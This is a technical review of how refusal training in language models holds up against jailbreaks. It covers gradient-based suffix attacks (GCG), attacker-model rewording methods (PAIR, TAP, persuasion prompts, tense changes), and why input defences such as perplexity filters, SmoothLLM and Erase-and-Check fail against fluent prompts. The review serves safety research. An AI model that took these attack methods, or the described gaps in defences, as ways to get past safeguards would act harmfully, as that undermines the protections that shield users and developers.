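# How refusal training in language models generalises to jailbreaks written in meaningful language

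## What refusal training does and how jailbreaks test it

Large language models learn to write by predicting text, much of it from the web, which includes instructions for fraud and malware. This pre-training gives them no particular tendency to refuse harmful requests. Refusal training is further fine-tuning that makes them refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful content from a model that would refuse a direct request for it.

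Some jailbreaks contain strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader, while others reword a harmful request in ordinary, fluent sentences. The fluent ones test most directly what refusal training teaches, because a model that had learned which requests are harmful should still recognise one after someone rewords it.

### How developers teach refusal

The simplest method is imitation. Take a mild request from Meta's paper on its 2023 chat models, *Llama 2* (2023): a guide meant to persuade readers that the Moon landing was a fake. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an annotator pairs this prompt, $x$, with a model reply, $y$, that declines and points to the evidence. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce

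$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The sum covers only the reply, so the model learns to produce the refusal and not the request.

The effect of refusal training depends heavily on which prompts are in the training set. Meta's annotators varied their prompts by topic of harm and style of question, and the styles included misspelling, metaphor, role play and false premises, so refusal data included some disguised requests as early as 2023. Later recipes deliberately add harmless prompts. The safety data in *LLM360 K2* (2025), a paper on an openly documented 65-billion-parameter model, combine direct harmful requests, adversarial ones, and safe requests that look dangerous. The training sets in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) contain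 two benign prompts for every harmful one, and each harmful prompt is paired with a reply chosen at random from a list of 20 stock refusals.

Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after a few thousand, because the model's own safe replies were often more detailed than the annotators', and went over to preference learning. Here people compare replies and do not have to write them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to provoke an Anthropic model into harmful answers and, at each turn, to pick the more harmful of two replies. Each choice yields a pair: a preferred reply $y_w$ (for the Moon request, the one that declines) and a dispreferred reply $y_l$ (the hoax guide). A separate reward model $r_\phi$ learns to score the first above the second by reducing

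$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

with $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any difference in score into a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes fresh replies to the training prompts, and the training seeks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right].$$

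The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the best policy under this objective is the starting model reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. One can turn that around and split the reward into a term that depends only on the prompt and a term that the language model itself supplies,

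$$\rho_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The prompt term cancels in a comparison of two replies to one prompt, which leaves a loss of the same form as the reward model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Each update makes the refusal of the Moon guide more likely and the guide less likely. Updates are largest for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

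Imitation learning (SFT) can teach a model to refuse harmful prompts but also make it refuse harmless ones, and preference learning (DPO) can reduce those wrong refusals. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, trained several open models on refusals in 44 languages, mixed with benign answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, SFT cut the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer from 15.9% to 1.7%, but refusals of closely matched harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 14.1%. DPO on the model's own samples brought those refusals down to 5.3% and left harmful answers at 2.0%. On OR-Bench, a separate set of harmless prompts that look risky, SFT raised the same model's refusals from 4.6% to 35.7%, and DPO lowered them only to 24.8%. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study of Hausa, found the same pattern. One SFT model wrongly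 refused 40.5% of benign prompts, and adding DPO reduced that to 11% while the model still refused every harmful prompt.

Adversarial training, the remaining method, goes looking for inputs on which the current model fails. An annotator's trick question stays the same once written, whereas an adversarial trainer keeps generating new ones as the model changes. R2D2, a procedure that Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and at every training step runs a search on eight of them. For the Moon request, the search would alter the prompt until the model gave a high probability to some compliant opening $t$, such as a cheerful promise of the guide. Two losses then act on the prompt that results:

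$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t\mid x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x).$$

One loss term lowers the probability of a compliant opening, and the other raises the probability of a fixed refusal. Training also includes an ordinary fine-tuning loss to preserve the model's general usefulness.

Leading laboratories have since moved away from the choice between complying and refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the supervised fine-tuning stage, a reasoning model answers each prompt with the written safety policy in its context, and the new model then learns to reproduce that reasoning and answer without the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, each answer gets a reward $r = h \cdot s$, the product of a helpfulness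 score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A full hoax guide would presumably score low on safety and a bare refusal low on helpfulness, while an account of how the hoax theory arose might score well on both. The scores are based on the output, and the apparent intent of the prompt matters less than it did before.

### The generalisation problem

None of these losses has a term for requests outside its finite set of training prompts. Adversarial training widens the set, but only to inputs its search can reach. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) point out in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* that nobody can add every reformulation of every harmful request, so alignment has to generalise from a few examples per harmful behaviour. Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) make a similar point in *SG-Bench* about prompt formats, such as multiple-choice questions or prompts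 with worked examples, which safety data also cannot cover in full.

A few examples fit many rules. Refusing to write the Moon guide is equally consistent with a rule against persuasive falsehoods, the topic of faked landings, the word "faked", or commands to write guides. Training data can distinguish these rules only if it includes a case where they lead to different responses, such as a harmless question about why some people believe the landing was staged. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* attributes some failures to models having to infer the desired behaviour from labelled examples instead of learning the standards directly, which makes their decision boundaries worse.

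A model that learns too broad a rule refuses harmless requests, as Llama 2 sometimes did when safe prompts contained words like "bomb". If the rule is too narrow, the model answers harmful requests that have been reworded. Yuan and colleagues report that o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model with refusal training, answered a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting fireworks but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks in general as a failure of invariance, in which the intent stays the same but a change in surface form stops the model from refusing.

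Models do infer something more general from refusal training than the examples they are shown, though how much more seems to differ from model to model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier studies in which preference training in English carried over to other languages. Newer evidence is more mixed. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of 200 English requests but to 13.7% of the translated variants, while Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 1% on both. However, their own training helped nearly as much in languages it left out as in those it included.

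### Kinds of attack

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, state the attacker's task formally. Given a harmful goal $G$ and a target model, the attacker must

$$\text{find } P \in \mathcal{T}^* \ \text{ subject to }\ \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(P), G) = \text{True}.$$

$\mathcal{T}^*$ is the set of all token sequences of any length, so the definition does not require $P$ to be language. The seed request is the plain request that an attack starts from.

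A token-level attack searches over individual tokens, usually for a string to add to the seed prompt, and keeps whatever makes a compliant answer more probable. The result usually reads as gibberish. A meaning-preserving attack uses fluent language and keeps the harmful goal, changing only the wording or framing. Examples include paraphrasing the request, changing its tense, adding a persuasive preamble, and having a second language model rewrite it repeatedly.

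Several well-known jailbreaks fit neither description. Base64 converts text into a string of letters and digits, in a format made for sending files, and leetspeak swaps letters for similar-looking numerals. Like ciphers, these encodings keep the whole meaning of the seed for anyone who can decode it, but the result does not look like prose. Role-play templates are fluent, but they wrap a fixed set of instructions around whatever request the attacker inserts, and the request itself may stay unchanged. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt distinguished jailbreaks that exploit competing objectives, setting the model's helpfulness against its safety training, from those that exploit mismatched generalisation, where the model can understand an input that its safety training did not cover. Templates tend to exploit competing objectives, and encodings tend to exploit mismatched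 generalisation. Counting either group as evidence about rewording would confuse the comparison.

### A map of the text a model can meet

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) draw the possible inputs as nested regions, with the safety data innermost.

| Region | Text in it | Typical inputs |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Safety fine-tuning data | Seed requests that the model refuses |
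| R1 | Text close to that data | Slight variations on those requests |
| R2 | The pre-training distribution, a proxy for what users write | Natural questions related to a seed |
| R3 | All text with meaning | Handwritten jailbreaks and prompts composed to persuade or deceive |
| R4 | All text, with or without meaning | Strings from token-level search |

Each region lies inside the next, except that part of R0 may lie outside R2. Safety should weaken with distance from R0, and attackers have the most freedom in the outermost region. Failures in R2 are the interesting case because someone with no intention of attacking the model could write such a prompt. A handwritten jailbreak has well-formed sentences but falls outside R2 because it resembles nothing an ordinary user would type. Addepalli and colleagues therefore require natural content as well as natural language.

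They turn the picture into a set of permitted prompts. An encoder, $\text{Enc}$, maps each text to a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the texts are, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. For a seed $x$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, the permitted prompts are

$$\mathcal{T}_{x,\varepsilon} = \{x' : x' \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{nat}} \ \wedge\ 1 - \cos(\text{Enc}(x), \text{Enc}(x')) < \varepsilon\},$$

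where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{nat}}$ is the set of prompts that occur naturally with respect to the training distribution. A radius of 0.3, for example, admits natural prompts whose similarity to the seed is above 0.7.

The distance is easy to compute, but the definition gives no test for whether a prompt belongs to $\mathcal{D}_{\text{nat}}$. Addepalli and colleagues approximate membership by asking a model for questions in plain terms, without suggesting a jailbreaking strategy or optimising against the target. Closeness in the embedding space is also only a rough proxy for having the same purpose. A guide that promotes the Moon hoax and one that debunks it would probably be close together. Moreover, their judge sees the new prompt and the reply but not the seed, so a success shows that there is something harmful near the seed, but not strictly that the model answered the seed itself. It is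 also unclear whether encoded requests belong to $\mathcal{D}_{\text{nat}}$, since Base64 text carries meaning and appears on the web but is not a natural way to ask a question.

### Measuring success

Studies in this area often use two public benchmarks from 2024. JailbreakBench holds 100 misuse behaviours in ten categories, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic. It also provides an archive of attack prompts and a leaderboard for attacks and defences. HarmBench is larger, with 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. Mazeika and colleagues used it to test 18 attacks on 33 models and defences of that period. They found that no attack worked on every model, though each model was vulnerable to at least one.

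A judge, which can be a rule, a model or a panel of people, decides whether a reply counts as harmful. The choice of judge matters. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 300 prompts and replies. A rule that matched strings agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while Llama-3-70B with a suitable prompt agreed 90.7% of the time.

The attack success rate (ASR) builds on these verdicts, and it comes in two forms. HarmBench counts attempts. If $c$ is 1 when the judge finds that a reply exhibits behaviour $y$ and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ test prompts $x_i$ and a target model $f$,

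$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i), y\big).$$

Other studies count seed requests. Addepalli and colleagues report ASR@$k/n$, the share of $M$ seeds for which at least $k$ out of $n$ prompts succeed:

$$\text{ASR@}k/n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\big(f(x_{ij}), y_j\big) \ge k\right].$$

Here $n$ is the attempt budget, the number of tries per seed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion allow 20 and count a seed as broken after a single unsafe reply. The rates per attempt and per seed can differ greatly for the same behaviour. If each try had an independent 5% chance of success, the rate per attempt would be 5%, while the rate per seed with 20 tries would be $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reported rate is therefore hard to interpret without its budget, and unequal budgets are one of several reasons why published rates are hard to compare.

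A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. This test reveals little unless the harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Llama 2 wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but a far larger share of a set that Meta had written to look alarming, which included a request for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack. People also disagree about which requests are harmless. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the benign labels in the data of Neuwinger and colleagues, who accept that their over-refusal figures may be too high.

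Perplexity, finally, measures how improbable a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right).$$

If the model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20; at one in 10,000, it would be 10,000. Meaningless strings usually have high perplexity, so a filter can reject any prompt above a threshold before the model answers. A harmful request reworded in fluent language has about the same low perplexity as an innocent question, so the filter is unlikely to catch it.

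## Attacks made of meaningless tokens

The best-known token-level attack is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the seed request unchanged and adds a short string of tokens, a suffix, after it. Because the prompt still contains the plain request that the model learned to refuse, GCG tests whether refusal survives interference from the text next to the request, rather than whether the model recognises a harmful request in new words.

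### What GCG optimises

An automated search needs a number that distinguishes a suffix that nearly works from a useless one. Zou and colleagues use the probability that the model begins its reply with a particular opening that agrees to the request. For the Moon request from the previous section, this target might be "Sure, here is a guide arguing that the Moon landing was a fake". A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that starts by complying will probably continue to comply. They rejected using the probability of a particular harmful text because a request usually has many possible answers and because such a target would tie the suffix to a single request. The target opening repeats the request because a suffix could make "Sure" alone more likely by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke, which wouldn't help the attacker.

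Let $x_{1:n}$ be the tokens of the prompt, suffix included, and $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ the $H$ tokens of the target opening. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\left(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\right),$$

and the search may change only the suffix tokens. This has the same form as the loss for supervised fine-tuning, with the roles swapped. Fine-tuning holds the prompt fixed and changes the weights until a refusal is likely, while GCG holds the weights fixed and changes the prompt until compliance is likely.

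With 20 suffix tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate how changing each token would affect the loss, and picks out promising swaps. It then measures the loss for a sample of these swaps, keeps the best one, and repeats the process. Computing the gradients requires access to the model's weights.

The search tends to produce gibberish because the loss has no term for how probable the suffix is. A fluent phrase therefore has no advantage over a jumble, and almost all of the $10^{90}$ candidates are jumbles. Zou and colleagues did find a readable fragment in one suffix. It amounted to an instruction to repeat the first sentence with "Sure" in front, which is close to the search's objective. They had the impression that readable pieces turned up more often when a search covered several requests and several models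 at once.

The method worked very well on the open models of 2023. A single suffix, optimised on 25 harmful requests, succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B and 84% to Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an earlier search method, succeeded on 35% of requests to the Llama model.

Zou and colleagues also briefly tried rewording requests. For those where GCG had failed against GPT-3.5, one of the team spent up to 30 seconds each rephrasing the readable part of the prompt, and nearly all of them then succeeded. The team did not test the rephrased requests without the suffixes, so it is unclear how much the suffixes contributed. But the result was an early hint that the model's refusals depended on the wording of the request.

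### R2D2: training a model against GCG

A model that fails on optimised suffixes can be trained on them, as in R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues chose GCG as R2D2's adversary because they found it the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. Generating new suffixes for every training update would be slow. GCG needed about 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor to produce one test case for a 7-billion-parameter model, so eight new cases for each of 500 updates would take a single processor about 55 days.

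R2D2 avoids this by carrying its pool of test cases over from one update to the next. The search for each case drawn for an update resumes where it left off and runs for only five more steps against the current model. Every 50 updates, the procedure resets 20% of the pool to keep the strings varied. The whole run took 16 hours on eight A100s.

The away loss is the one of R2D2's losses that directly opposes GCG's loss. When a suffix works and the compliant opening has a probability of 0.99, the away loss is about 4.6; when the probability is 0.01, it is about 0.01. Training therefore acts mostly on the suffixes that currently succeed, and the procedure does not rewrite the request.

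The training clearly worked against GCG. Mazeika and colleagues report an ASR per attempt of 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG's search could no longer reduce its loss. The training seemed to reduce general ability only modestly. The model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and knowledge, while a comparable Mistral model scored 6.5.

The appendix to *HarmBench* lists the results by attack. The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and much the same chat training but no training to refuse. The figures below are percentages of attempts on the benchmark's test behaviours. The GCG figures differ slightly from those in the main text.

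| Attack | What the target model receives | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | The seed alone | 67.8 | 15.0 | 0.6 |
| GCG | The seed with an optimised suffix | 69.4 | 6.3 | 31.9 |
| Human jailbreaks | The seed inside a handwritten template | 66.5 | 13.7 | 0.7 |
| AutoDAN | A prompt evolved from handwritten jailbreaks | 75.6 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Zero-Shot | A prompt that another model wrote without feedback | 61.2 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
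| Stochastic Few-Shot | A prompt that another model wrote from its best earlier tries | 63.7 | 43.1 | 5.0 |
| PAIR | A request that another model kept rewriting | 59.1 | 47.8 | 9.4 |
| TAP | The same, with a branching search | 67.8 | 61.9 | 9.1 |
| TAP-Transfer | TAP prompts developed against GPT-4 | 70.2 | 54.9 | 7.8 |

R2D2 cut GCG's success by 63 percentage points, but Stochastic Few-Shot's by only 21, PAIR's by 11 and TAP's by 6. Zephyr answered two-thirds of direct requests without any jailbreak, so its results are a poor guide to how strong each attack is. R2D2's own 15% compliance with direct requests is a better baseline. The contrast is sharpest on the "standard" behaviours, which exclude copyrighted text and requests with long background material. On these, R2D2 complied with 1.3% of direct requests and no GCG prompts, while TAP succeeded in 78.6% of attempts.

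Training on gibberish also made two fluent attacks, the human templates and AutoDAN, less effective. The human templates contain the seed in its original wording, as does every case in R2D2's pool. A model that had learned to refuse a familiar request regardless of the surrounding text would do well on both and still fail when the request was reworded. Adapting to the target's replies can explain at most part of the success of PAIR and TAP, since the TAP-Transfer prompts never had any feedback from R2D2 and still succeeded more than half the time. Rewording alone was not enough either, as the Zero-Shot prompts succeeded only 7.1% of the time. The rewordings that worked had first been selected by testing them against some model, though not necessarily R2D2.

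Llama 2 was weaker than R2D2 against GCG but far stronger against PAIR and TAP. Meta had trained it through several rounds of attacks written by people. Each model best resisted the attacks that resembled its training. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two also differ in base model and amount of safety data, and Llama 2 tended to refuse too much. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several dissimilar attacks to give general robustness.

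R2D2, which was hardened against optimised strings, is also vulnerable to a change of tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it on 100 seed requests, with 20 tries per seed and GPT-4 as judge. The share of seeds that got a harmful answer rose from 23% for direct requests to 94% in the future tense and 98% in the past tense, the highest past-tense rate of the eight models in their main comparison. With Llama-3 70B as a stricter judge, the share rose less, from 21% for direct requests to 56% in the past tense and 65% in the future tense.

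### Suffixes on models they were not built for

GCG needs a model's weights, so someone attacking a closed model has to build the suffix on an open model and hope that it transfers. Suffixes often did transfer in 2023. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tried them on 388 requests. Counting a request as broken if any of their suffixes worked, they reached 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 66.0% on PaLM-2, 47.9% on Claude 1 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2. Direct requests with no suffix succeeded at most 8% of the time. They warned against reading too much into the GPT results, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's conversations and was in some sense a copy of it. Transfer rose during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, apparently because the suffix became too specialised to the models it was built on.

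By 2024, transfer to a newer model had almost disappeared. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took suffixes optimised on Vicuna for individual requests and tried them on two OpenAI models. With Llama-3 70B as judge, the ASR was 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. They see this as part of a pattern in which developers patch known attacks while new ones keep working. Vicuna's similarity to GPT-3.5, whose output it was trained on, would also explain the gap. Both explanations could be true, and this test can't separate them.

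More recent evidence fits the kinship explanation well. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) built GCG strings on the small open model Qwen3-4B and kept the tasks where they worked. The strings succeeded about 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. However, these tests used prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and succeeds if the agent carries them out. The rates therefore measure how well optimised strings transfer between models, and only indirectly how well those models refuse harmful requests.

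What makes one suffix transfer and another fail? Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open models and tried them on the other requests, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. They then looked for properties that predicted success. One was how similar in meaning the new request was to the one for which they had built the suffix. Others drew on the refusal direction, a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the activation for request $i$ alone, $\mathbf{a}_{ij}$ the activation with suffix $j$ attached, and $\mathbf{v}$ the refusal direction, then the "suffix push" is

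$$\Delta_{ij} = \langle \mathbf{a}_i, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \langle \mathbf{a}_{ij}, \mathbf{v}\rangle,$$

the amount by which the suffix moves the model away from refusal.

Similarity in meaning explained at most 4.8% of the variation. Push was the strongest predictor on three of the four models and the second strongest on Vicuna, after how strongly the request alone aligned with refusal. With the other predictors at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and about 37 on Llama 2. To test whether the relation was causal, Ball and colleagues added a reward for push to the GCG loss on Llama 3.2. The best setting produced an increase in transfer that was small in absolute terms, from 1.4% to 2.1% of trials, and stronger settings lowered transfer.

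So whether a suffix succeeds has little to do with what the request is about, which supports treating such attacks as interference with refusal rather than as a test of what the model understands by harm. The wording of the request still had some effect, since suffixes worked slightly less often when Ball and colleagues rephrased requests to align more closely with the refusal direction. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters. The evidence on transfer between models is weaker than the evidence within them, because it covers only one pair, Qwen and Llama 3.2, and in one direction success was too rare to yield any significant predictor.

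### Why such strings are easy to filter

Optimised suffixes are easy to catch even if the model itself is vulnerable to them, most obviously because of their high perplexity. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement by Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. A threshold at that level catches most of them but also some innocent prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas added a small classifier that considers the prompt's length as well as its perplexity.

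The strings are also fragile. A suffix is the product of a search over exact tokens, and changing a character usually changes the tokens into which the model splits the text. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes $N$ copies of the prompt, alters random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the replies. Suppose that the alteration breaks the attack in any one copy with probability $\alpha$. The defence then succeeds with probability

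$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies, this is about 99% when $\alpha = 0.8$ but about 0.2% when $\alpha = 0.1$, so the vote works well only if the disruption is reliable. According to Pratap and colleagues, altering 10% of the characters brought GCG's success rate below 1% in the published tests.

Erase-and-Check relies on the attack being at the end of the prompt. It deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit $d$, and runs a safety filter on every shortened version. If the attack is a suffix of at most $d$ tokens, one of those versions is the harmful request without the suffix. The defence therefore provably detects attacked prompts at least as often as the filter detects plain harmful requests. The published certified accuracies for its two filters are 92% and 99%.

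An attacker who knows about a filter can optimise against it too. Zou and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, pointing out that detectors of adversarial images had all failed this way. But to get past a perplexity filter, the string has to become more probable as text, and the more probable it becomes, the more it resembles a fluent attack.

### An audit with fluent prompts

In August 2026 Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defences that work on the input, most of them developed against attacks like GCG. They stated the assumption each defence depends on and, before looking at the data, predicted what would happen if an attack violated it. They then ran 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources on six open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge. The prompts included role play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios and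 paraphrases. Without any defence, the mean ASR, counted over prompts, was 13.3%.

| Defence | Assumption | What fluent attacks do to it | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | The attack sits in a suffix that breaks when a few characters change | A story means the same with some letters swapped | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | The attack is a block of text at the end | The intent runs through the whole prompt | 13.2% |
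| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masking words and having the model fill them in washes the attack out | The context lets the model restore the request | 10.7% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Paraphrasing breaks the attack | A faithful paraphrase keeps the harmful meaning | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | Attacks are improbable text | The prompts are no less probable than ordinary ones | 11.5% |
| Sequential monitor | Signs of harm build up turn by turn | Each turn looks harmless on its own | 42.1% (conversations) |

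The last figure comes from a different test, in which the attacker spread a goal over four turns, so it can't be compared with the others.

Some of the predicted patterns appeared clearly in the results. Erase-and-Check gave an attack success rate of 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as one would expect if no particular stretch of text carried the attack. The perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The monitor raised an alarm less often in conversations that ended in a jailbreak (12%) than in those that did not (15%).

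The changes in mean ASR deserve less weight. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts with no defence, so a defence could show a benefit only on Phi-4, which started at 24%, and Granite 4.1, which started at 56%. The results also seem fairly noisy. A perplexity filter can only block prompts, yet Gemma 4 went from 0% to 5% with one in place, so the rise must have come from something else, such as variation between runs or errors by the judge. Pratap and colleagues stress that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, raising its ASR from 24% to 38%. The effect is plausible, since random typos might make a request look less like the ones the model had learned to refuse. But the statistical evidence is modest ($p \approx 0.03$), and it comes from one of 30 combinations of model and defence, with no correction for multiple comparisons. The largest change was an improvement, with Self-Denoised Smoothing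 cutting Granite's ASR from 56% to 28%.

The audit also lacks a control, because it ran only fluent prompts. The evidence that these defences stop gibberish comes from the original papers, which tested other models. The audit counts PAIR among the token-level attacks, although PAIR writes ordinary sentences. Much of the audit's own collection consists of elaborate role-play scenarios rather than simple rewordings. The argument from the defences' assumptions is stronger than the averages. Erase-and-Check's proof requires a removable suffix, and a reworded request has none. Alon and Kamfonas noted that their perplexity method fails on prompts written by people.

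For single-turn prompts, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence. Phi-4 and Granite accounted for nearly all the successful jailbreaks under every defence, while the other four models never exceeded 11%. The ranking changed in conversations. DeepSeek-R1 had refused every single-turn prompt when undefended, but it produced harmful content in 75.7% of the four-turn attacks, the highest rate of the six models.

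## Attacks that rewrite a request until it is answered

R2D2 resisted optimised strings but often failed against PAIR and TAP, two methods in which one language model (the attacker) rewords a harmful request for another (the target). In a third method, PAP, the attacker adds persuasion. All three produce fluent prompts and need no access to the target's weights, but they usually allow many attempts per request. A high success rate can therefore mean either that the target fails on most rewordings or only that the attacker tried until it found a rare one that worked.

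### How PAIR, TAP and PAP work

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement). The attacker starts with the seed request, instructions for its task and a few worked examples. It writes a candidate prompt, which the target answers without seeing any earlier candidates, and a judge scores the answer. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the candidate, the answer and the score, and writes a revised prompt. For example, if the target declines to write the Moon guide because it would mislead readers, the attacker can change the framing to address that reason. The run ends when a prompt succeeds, and returns that prompt, or ends after a set number of rounds. Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations of up to three rounds each, so each seed request got at most 90 attempts.

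TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, turns PAIR's chain of revisions into a tree. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) tests a version in which the attacker writes four variants of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model discards any variant that no longer asks for the same information, such as a request to debunk the Moon hoax. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. If an answer scores 10, the run ends and returns its prompt. Otherwise the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round with their histories, for at most ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variant per round and no discarding. The relevance check keeps TAP fairly close to the definition of a meaning-preserving attack, though the check is only as reliable as the evaluator.

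To create persuasive adversarial prompts (PAP), Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, collected 40 persuasion techniques from social science, including logical appeal, expert endorsement and storytelling, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to apply them. Given a seed request and the name of a technique, the fine-tuned model writes one persuasive rewording. It gets no feedback from the target, so the procedure ends after it has written a prompt for each chosen technique.

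The best-known PAP result is a success rate above 92% on Llama 2 7B Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The attacker was allowed ten trials per request, and Zeng and colleagues had first retrained it on prompts that had worked in earlier experiments. The rate therefore does not measure how often a single rewording succeeds without such training.

### Separating wording from search

If a model refuses a request but answers a single rewording written without seeing any of its replies, the refusal depended on the original wording, and someone with no plan to attack the model could run into the same failure. The share of such rewordings that succeed shows how common these failures are. A search guided by the model's replies shows whether an attacker can find a failure at all, however rare it is. GCG uses search but almost no natural wording, while a single PAP prompt uses natural wording and no search.

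Repetition alone can produce very high rates. If each independent try had a 5% chance of success, PAIR's 90 tries would break about 99% of seeds. Feedback makes the chance vary from one try to the next, so the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds becomes

$$S_{\text{guided}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the chance of success on try $i$ after all earlier tries have failed. Feedback helps to the extent that it raises $q_i$ above what a fresh, blind rewording would achieve.

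It is not entirely clear how much feedback helps PAIR. When Chao and colleagues let it run for up to 12 rounds against Vicuna, it was most likely to succeed on the first or second query of a conversation, and further rounds added less and less. This suggests that PAIR relies more on trying many starting points than on revising its prompts. But PAIR succeeds on easy requests early, leaving the hard ones for later rounds, so its success rate could fall even if feedback was useful.

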